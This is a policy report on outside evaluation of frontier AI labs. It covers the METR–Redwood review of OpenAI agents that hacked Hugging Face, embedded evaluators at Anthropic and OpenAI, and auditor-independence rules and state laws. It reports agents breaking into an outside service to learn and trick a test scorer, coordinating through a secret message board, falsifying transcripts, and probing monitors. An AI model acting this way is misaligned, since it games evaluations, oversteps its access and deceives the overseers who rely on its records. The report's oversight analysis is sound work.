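METR and Redwood published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 37-page report covered events before and after the attack, while METR and Redwood's 91-page report focused on how the agents had worked together. OpenAI had already disclosed the secret message board at a security conference on 5 August.

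In July, OpenAI reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. The outside reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. A company that responded by hiding the solutions more carefully would therefore not stop agents from trying to deceive the scorer.

The outsiders could also check whether OpenAI had given them complete records. An employee's assurance about this would hardly have been credible. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. They wrote in a draft that the records had gaps, and on the third visit OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The team then took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agents that had written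 them. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts were missing small parts. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of more than 7% of the transcripts, mostly as obvious experiments.

The team depended on OpenAI's staff for much of this. OpenAI's researchers explained how they had assembled the data, and one of them helped examine almost 19 million other entries for hidden messages. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions so the team could test its reconstruction of the timeline. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. The team would have had trouble learning this from the transcripts, and the agreed scope prevented it from investigating further. Outsiders get such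 hints only if employees feel free to talk, and OpenAI dismissed the team's contact, Korbak, about a month after the report came out.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. This is not an endorsement by METR or Redwood. The team had not seen the report before publication, and confirming OpenAI's claims was outside its scope.

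### Dependence on the companies' goodwill

Members of the LessWrong forum criticised these terms in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One argued that no other industry would call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse METR access next time. Another thought the team should have publicly withdrawn when it became clear that the agents had begun to cooperate before the period the team was allowed to study.

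The case for withdrawing is weaker than it looks. The agents set up the main message board on 8 July, within the agreed dates, and the team had the transcript of the agent that started it. OpenAI also provided one transcript from 26 June at the team's request. The critic is right that the report explains the attack better than it explains the agents' habit of cooperating, which had developed earlier. But if the team had withdrawn, the public would have learned only that OpenAI was restricting the investigation. By staying, the team could report both the restrictions and its findings. Withdrawal would make more sense if a company hid the main finding and also forbade the investigators to mention the gap.

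Wijk and colleagues admit that concern about future access influenced how they drafted the report and negotiated redactions. They explain that METR can't do its work without good relations with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. The second reason is stronger, because a company that opens its records can get bad publicity that a more secretive competitor avoids. The team stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been more critical if METR had been sure of getting access again.

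METR's reviews of Anthropic offer some evidence about how far METR softens its findings. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it reviewed three reports or report sections and agreed with the overall conclusion every time. The risks may really have been low, or METR may have been reluctant to disagree. METR did publicly criticise Anthropic's evidence as inadequate in May, and Anthropic still worked with it afterwards. But no one has yet seen how a company would treat METR for concluding that a model was too dangerous to use. A reader commenting on the Frontier Risk Report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

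METR also cites good relations as a reason for letting companies leave silently, and says it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability". Companies are presumably more willing to try a new process if they can leave without a scandal. Without that option, the first report might have covered fewer than four companies. This argument will be weaker for the next round, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026, because the companies now know what to expect. METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

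METR could reveal how many companies had left but not which ones, though there are so few frontier developers that readers could probably guess. It would be better to let companies leave silently only until METR delivers its private reports. A company could still back out if it was nervous about the process, but it could no longer leave unnoticed because it disliked the findings.

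## Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and could study only what the company had agreed to. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much deeper access. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he asked every frontier AI company to promise "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". In the full passage, quoted by Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, he says these evaluators should check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether models do what their developers intend), including in the training process. He also asked companies to slow down, and called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to do so. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators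 this access regardless of what its competitors did.

Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, including "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessments.

Employees can usually read internal discussions, question colleagues and stay for years, but they can't publish what they learn. An evaluator with "employee-like" access needs much of that access and also the freedom to publish. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish before the first agreement, because they feared for their trade secrets. The article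 also cites an unnamed source as saying that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see this material and give the public their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic says they need expertise, independence (holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally), access that extends to training and safeguards,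 and freedom to publish.

Few evaluators get all of this at once. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, among others |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions | |
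| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, which METR's published reviews don't cover. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. Accenture also has narrower rights than METR for now. Anthropic is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

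The approval rule in the lowest tier is a serious restriction. If SecureBio found that Anthropic's safeguards did little to stop someone who wanted help with a pathogen, Anthropic could block the report. It might have good reason to, since the details could show others how to get the same help. But the details could be cut without suppressing the conclusion, as is done in the higher tiers.

Starting new evaluators on a narrow task lets them show that they can keep secrets before they see more confidential information. It also gives them a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic decides who gets more access.

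### METR's team at Anthropic

METR has six employees embedded at Anthropic. They have desks there, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic issued them work laptops. They can use roughly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

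Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. The first two have little to do with most questions about a model's safety, but architecture can be more relevant. Anthropic withholds it because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so.

The leak investigation at OpenAI concerned a design that reportedly revealed less of a model's thinking, which shows why evaluators might need to know about architecture. If METR suspected that Anthropic was planning a similar design, it could test how much a finished model's written reasoning reveals. To learn about the design before training, when it would be easiest to change, the team would probably have to ask for an exception, and Anthropic would decide whether to share one of its most valuable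 secrets.

METR's team also works behind an information barrier. Its members have signed binding agreements, and other METR staff can't see their work, even staff who work with Anthropic on another project. This makes it harder for Anthropic's secrets to reach a competitor through a METR colleague evaluating that competitor's models. But the colleagues best placed to spot a mistake in the team's analysis can't check the confidential evidence.

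Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. This is very different from METR's work with OpenAI in June, when METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it and METR agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

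How useful this is depends on how Anthropic interprets the categories. A separate METR investigation, which began well before the embedded team arrived, provides some evidence of how it does so. On 5 November, METR published a report on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, but readers could not see all the reasons for this estimate. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic had also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

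Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but it could justify hiding almost anything about how Anthropic builds better models. Still, Anthropic let METR publish an uncomfortable conclusion in the same month that it planned to go public. This suggests that Anthropic could keep its promise not to veto findings even when it is under commercial pressure, though readers often have to take METR's word for the evidence.

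### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations and gave each a specific task, instead of admitting one team with wide access.

**Apollo Research** will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. According to the announcements quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the team will test four claims:

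1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

The third claim depends on the fourth, since a record showing no attempts is weak evidence if the monitors can't detect them. Apollo will start with selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and behaviour that the monitors flagged. OpenAI will also provide computing power for Apollo's own tests and researchers who can explain the material.

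Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims. Both will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information from the team on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", as Mother Jones reported.

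**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards for success, which can also teach it to cheat. METR will be able to sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, and records from the systems that monitor it for misalignment. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within that run. OpenAI admits in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

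OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but haven't settled its scope. It would follow a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research attacked the systems that monitor OpenAI's internal agents. METR reported in October that the two had found several new vulnerabilities.

**Transluce**, a research lab that evaluates AI models, has six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are and what they miss. OpenAI will give it selected models, the tests and their results, and documents from its safety case, the company's argument that a model is safe enough. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, when OpenAI would also explain how test results influence its release decisions. Without that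 explanation, Transluce can't tell whether OpenAI acts on the results.

**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will use the company's own software to monitor training and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make models safer, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. The arrangement fits what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, in which outsiders lend their expertise without necessarily testing the developer's claims. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's reported interest in buying the company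 makes it awkward for Goodfire to judge OpenAI.

OpenAI's general protocols include a secure workspace on its premises, a procedure for disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, and "responsible disclosure periods" before publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already asked in September for time to fix what assessors found before they published it. Such a delay makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit, but less sense for a finding that OpenAI had ignored its own monitors, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

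### What evaluators can do with what staff tell them

Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the team, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak with more people.

Even when a conversation is approved, Apollo can publish information from it only if OpenAI confirms the information in a formal attestation or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that one of the monitors was off for ten days during training. If OpenAI won't attest to this, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If those records are incomplete, or OpenAI won't share them, Apollo can disclose only that OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

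Such a rule is reasonable because the engineer may have misremembered, or may not know that a second monitor was running at the time. An attestation also commits the company to a fact. And because Apollo can report a refusal to attest, OpenAI has some incentive to confirm true statements.

But with every request, Apollo reveals to OpenAI what it has heard. If only two of the approved employees worked on that monitor, OpenAI can easily guess who mentioned it. The engineer may well foresee this, especially since OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over their outside contacts less than two months before the programme began. California's SB 53 wouldn't protect the engineer either. Apollo could reduce the risk by asking OpenAI to confirm many facts at once, including some that Apollo had learned from documents, so that no request points to one person.

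Evaluators are also least likely to find independent proof of things that only staff can tell them. Under Apollo's terms, the report would omit a remark like the one an OpenAI researcher made to METR's team about training agents to collaborate, unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found other evidence.

### The terms side by side

The Anthropic column describes METR's team unless it names someone else. OpenAI's terms vary between the four assessors.

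| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chooses the evaluators | OpenAI chooses the assessors and in many cases approves each team member |
| Payment | METR uses its own funds; Anthropic pays Accenture | METR takes no payment; OpenAI gives Apollo and Transluce tools and computing power |
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Apollo: four claims about subversion. METR: one training run. Transluce: alignment tests. Goodfire: model internals during training |
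| Access | Roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records for each task |
| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo and Transluce can speak with approved researchers |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in general, model architecture | Internal Slack; also anything OpenAI withholds from Apollo on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
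| Redaction | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can publicly object | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Apollo needs attestation or independent proof for what staff say; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more planned |

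### Accenture and the evaluators' open letter

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic announced the partnership on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Faculty will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as promising access "comparable to an employee's", although the details were "still being worked out". By October, Accenture's access was narrower than METR's.

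The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Its signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools is hard to reconcile with the letter's rule against evaluators having other significant business with the company they evaluate. If Accenture reported that the tools were dangerous, it could lose sales as well as a customer. The letter's rules allow a fee for the evaluation, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings.

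Anthropic argues in its defence that Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice, which few safety researchers do. Accenture also has the money to build a large team, and it is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client. The partnership isn't exclusive, and Anthropic expects several evaluators to work in each company at once. If Accenture evaluated a model too leniently, METR might notice. But this check works only if the independent evaluators test the same things, and METR's six people can't repeat everything a billion-dollar programme does.

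Accenture could be very useful for finding faults that Anthropic wants to fix. The public should give less weight to its favourable conclusions, at least until it gives up its other business with Anthropic or someone else pays for the evaluations. Anthropic's own standard is that an evaluator shouldn't depend on the company financially.

METR takes no payment for risk assessments, so it meets the letter's conditions more easily. Its critics object instead to its personal connections. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but this doesn't address the personal connections. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from the work if it had to follow the independence rules for accountants, who would normally have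 a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

All three researchers OpenAI dismissed say that the November agreements are a retreat from Altman's promise and make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. Mikita Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He says he asked his colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given what Altman had already promised publicly, and nobody had a good answer.

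The three are in dispute with OpenAI, but readers can check this point themselves by comparing the pledge with the published terms. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made much the same criticism to NPR. She said that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots," but that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

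OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said that OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, which she described as the most important ones for checking timely safety claims. According to ITPro, OpenAI also presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi finds it plausible that the assessments satisfy the Accord, but notes that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

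It is hard to find a reasonable definition of "employee-like" that fits a six-week visit with a list of approved contacts and no access to Slack, though OpenAI is right that the term has no agreed definition. The evaluators' tasks also fall short of Amodei's proposal, which Altman said OpenAI would match. Under it, evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and study the alignment of models and their training. OpenAI's four assessments mostly address the last of these. None is mainly meant to check whether the company follows its own safety practices, and METR didn't get the review of incidents it asked for.

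The agreements still have value. Apollo's four claims are central to whether OpenAI can trust its own models, and a team that sees training records can test those claims much better than one that sees only a finished product. thezvi criticizes the terms but considers them reasonable as a first step. OpenAI could show that it intends them as a first step by giving Apollo or METR a longer stay, access to Slack and permission to speak with any willing employee.

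### Six people for a whole company

Anthropic's agreement with METR is much closer to the September pledges, but METR's team may be too small for the work. Anthropic already had about 1,300 employees in 2025, more than 200 for each member of the team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that employee-level access gives the team as much to read as an employee has, including risk reviews, training documents, incident reports and test results. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with this material while also having to design its own evaluations.

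Other security specialists were more positive. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week and hoped it would become standard. Krell also said he would rather have the agreement than not, but he questioned how much confidence the results can justify.

A small team can find real problems. In March 2026, METR reported that one staff member had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems in three weeks. But that person worked on only a subset of the systems, so the findings reveal little about the rest. Similarly, METR's team at Anthropic can prove that something is wrong in the places it examines, but it would need far more people, or a carefully chosen sample, to conclude that the company as a whole is keeping its commitments.

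AI could help with the reading, but Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators in METR's work at OpenAI, wrote afterwards that the AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. At Anthropic, METR might also have to rely on the company's own models to search for evidence about those models.

Apollo's team at OpenAI is the same size but has only four claims to test, so it can probably examine each in more depth than METR can examine any one part of Anthropic. METR's team, however, can change direction when something looks wrong, and is also likely to hear about problems that nobody thought to put in a contract. Krell suggests adding evaluators as the models become more capable. Anthropic's plan for several organisations would do this if enough of them get access like METR's.

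### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so examiners work on the premises to notice dangerous decisions before they harm the public. The same reasoning applies to an AI company whose most capable models run internally months before launch. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

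The most important difference between a bank examiner and METR is authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, so the bank can't remove the examiner, and the regulator can order the bank to change its practices. METR can only publish. Gyges stresses that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time, and concludes that calling METR a meaningful check looks suspiciously like an attempt to avoid real oversight. He wrote this a month before the agreement, whose publication terms address part of his objection. They prevent Anthropic from quietly suppressing a bad report, but don't require it to act on one.

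Examiners also have more colleagues and more institutional experience to draw on. Krell notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, which rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Rotation keeps examiners from becoming too friendly with the bank's staff. METR would find it hard to rotate its evaluators, since few people have the necessary skills and many of them already know someone at Anthropic.

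METR's team has one advantage over bank examiners, because it can tell the public what it thinks of Anthropic. Regulators usually keep examiners' findings about individual banks confidential, partly to avoid frightening depositors. METR has no regulator behind it, so it has to rely on publicity, which works only as long as customers, investors or politicians care about the findings. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a harsh report, METR could tell the public about that too, but it could no longer see what Anthropic did next.

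## Rules for an auditor's independence in proposals and laws

METR had to negotiate its terms with Anthropic, which can end the arrangement at any time. Accountants who audit listed companies have less to negotiate, because laws and professional rules determine who may do the work and who can bar a bad auditor from the profession. In 2026, researchers and legislators tried to write similar rules for AI.

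*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest proposal, in which private auditors, commercial or nonprofit, would verify developers' safety and security claims with deep access to unpublished information. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if governments adopted the proposal. The paper states that not every author endorses every claim.

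### Safeguards in the *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal

Brundage and colleagues don't consider a company's internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own, even if they have some independence from the product teams. They also set conditions for outsiders:

- **Shares:** The lead auditor may not directly own shares in the company. Other team members may, if they disclose them. Many experts hold shares from earlier jobs and can't easily sell them while the company is private.
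- **Other business:** An audit firm must keep its audits strictly apart from consulting, which would be hard for Accenture.
- **Income:** No single client should provide a material share of the firm's revenue.
- **Job changes:** People who move between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction, need a cooling-off period. An auditor who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to go easy on it, and one who has just left may be judging her own work.
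- **Contracts:** Standard terms would stop companies from choosing whichever evaluator accepts the weakest ones.

If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. Outsiders can't tell an honest refusal from a dishonest one, and this rule partly solves that problem because the company has to justify its refusal or accept a worse report.

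Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The nonprofit would set standards, inspect audits and revoke the accreditation of bad auditors. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Its board would need many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, so that neither industry could take control of it.

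### Why it matters who pays

A company that pays its auditor can influence the findings without asking for anything. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1 million a year and usually keeps the same auditor for five years. If the developer hires someone else after a harsh first report, the auditor loses the other $4 million. A ban on fees that depend on the findings doesn't prevent this loss, because the annual fee is the same whatever the auditor finds.

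The market can favour leniency even if every auditor is honest. Some auditors are stricter than others, and if companies tend to rehire the lenient ones, lenient audit firms will grow. Brundage and colleagues say that competition for clients led financial auditors to approve accounts too readily before the 2008 financial crisis.

The best evidence on rules for auditor independence comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to hire outside auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half, chosen at random, continued to select and pay their own auditors. The researchers assigned each of the others an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team repeat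 some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This reduction was modest, but it shows that more honest audits changed the factories' behavior as well as improving the state's information.

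The experiment is strong evidence that the usual arrangement can corrupt audits. But the researchers introduced several changes together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central payment alone. A law that copied only the payment rule might achieve much less.

Some of the reforms would also be harder to carry out in AI. A second team can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again, but two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Random assignment needs many interchangeable auditors, and few organisations can test a model for biological risks. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish factories for a bad reading. A central pool would not reduce METR's main dependence, which is on access rather than fees. To remove that dependence too, a law would have to require developers to admit the auditor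 they were assigned.

Repeat checks look the easiest to transfer to AI auditing. An oversight body could repeat one audit in five with a second team that has the same access, then compare the conclusions. The comparison could expose an auditor who had ignored an obvious problem, and that auditor would risk more than losing a client.

### How an income cap would affect a small evaluator

In other industries, rules on auditors' independence often treat a firm as too dependent on a client once that client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues think AI might need a higher limit because there are few frontier developers.

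A hypothetical evaluator has an annual income of $5 million. Donors give it $3 million, and three developers pay it $1 million, $600,000 and $400,000 for audits. The largest client provides 20% of the evaluator's total income but 50% of its audit fees.

If a 15% cap applied to total income, the evaluator would have to reduce its work for the largest client from $1 million to about $706,000. To keep that work at $1 million, it would need a total income of almost $6.7 million. If the cap applied to fees alone, an evaluator with only three clients couldn't comply, however it divided the work. It would need at least seven paying clients under a 15% cap and ten under a 10% cap, and there may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it.

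A consulting firm with $50 billion in annual revenue could earn $1 billion a year from one developer, and that would be only 2% of its revenue. The cap would therefore restrict a small specialist much more than a large consultancy, even though the consultancy may have a greater conflict of interest if it also sells the developer's products. This is a good reason to combine a cap with the rule against other business. Counting donations as income would also help nonprofits that charge for some of their work, though regulators would then need to know who the donors are.

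### Four levels of assurance

An audit can be right about the model it examined but miss risks elsewhere in the company. For example, a public chatbot might have good safeguards while staff use a version with wider permissions and weaker monitoring. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own tests, so an audit of OpenAI's public products could easily have missed the danger.

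Brundage and colleagues want each report to state how much confidence it justifies. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, with cost estimates they call very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs and written reasoning from several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents | Deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
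| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training and testing logs, safety documents, records of incidents and decisions, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
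| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The independence rules also become stricter with each level. At level 1, the auditor only has to make standard disclosures of conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds cooling-off periods and requires the auditor to have a range of clients. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit, and an oversight body receives the full report. Level 4 would probably need government involvement, and might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

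The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 for the most advanced ones in the near term. It describes METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report as one of the first level 1 audits. METR's embedded team now has much deeper access and takes no fee, but it doesn't reach level 3 because Anthropic keeps some material off limits and six people can't monitor every major decision. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

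### What Illinois and California require

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Advocates had wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state kept it in its law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

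California instead passed two laws about the auditors themselves, and Governor Newsom signed them in September. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 sets up a register that anyone who audits compliance with state AI law must join. The table compares the three laws, using the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the final texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

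| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Large frontier developers need an audit every year from 2028 | Auditors can apply for designation; the state must publish criteria by 2028 | Auditors must register from 2029 |
| Who counts as independent | An auditor with no financial interest in the developer, and the reverse | An auditor that doesn't depend on the company's operations or management and is free from its control | An auditor with no interest or relationship likely to impair its objectivity |
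| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The company, at market rates | Usually the company, which may pay a reasonable fee |
| What the auditor may see | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | No right of access | No right of access, but the report must describe any gaps |
| Confidentiality | The developer may impose confidentiality and other security rules | No specific duty, but the state must consider security lapses when it decides on suspensions | No specific duty in the final text |
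| Who checks the auditor | Nobody in particular | The state, which can suspend or end a designation | The state, which can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register |

All three laws let the audited company pay its auditor. Illinois and SB 813 forbid payments that depend on the result, but neither limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. So the financial incentive that Duflo and colleagues removed in Gujarat remains.

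### How strict the Illinois audit is

The auditor under the Illinois law checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main safety section. That section requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but lets the developer decide which results count as dangerous. A company with a weak framework could therefore get a good report by following it.

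The audit must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power. An auditor could therefore report that the head of safety has no authority to delay a launch, even if the developer never promised that authority in its framework.

The right of access is broad, but the developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict their notes and copies. These precautions against leaks are reasonable, but they could leave an auditor without the evidence to defend a finding that the developer disputes. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. A developer that wanted one audit to satisfy both states would have to let the auditor keep more than Illinois requires.

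Illinois's law requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General can ask for the report, but the developer may make the same redactions in their copy. The law gives the auditor no right to object publicly. METR has better terms at Anthropic, where it can say publicly that a redaction goes too far. However, the Illinois law has the advantage that a developer can't decline the audit or end it after a bad year, although it can choose a different auditor.

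A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The first-time maximum is close to the estimated price of a level 2 audit, so the fine alone wouldn't deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The publicity and the prospect of a lawsuit by the Attorney General are probably stronger deterrents.

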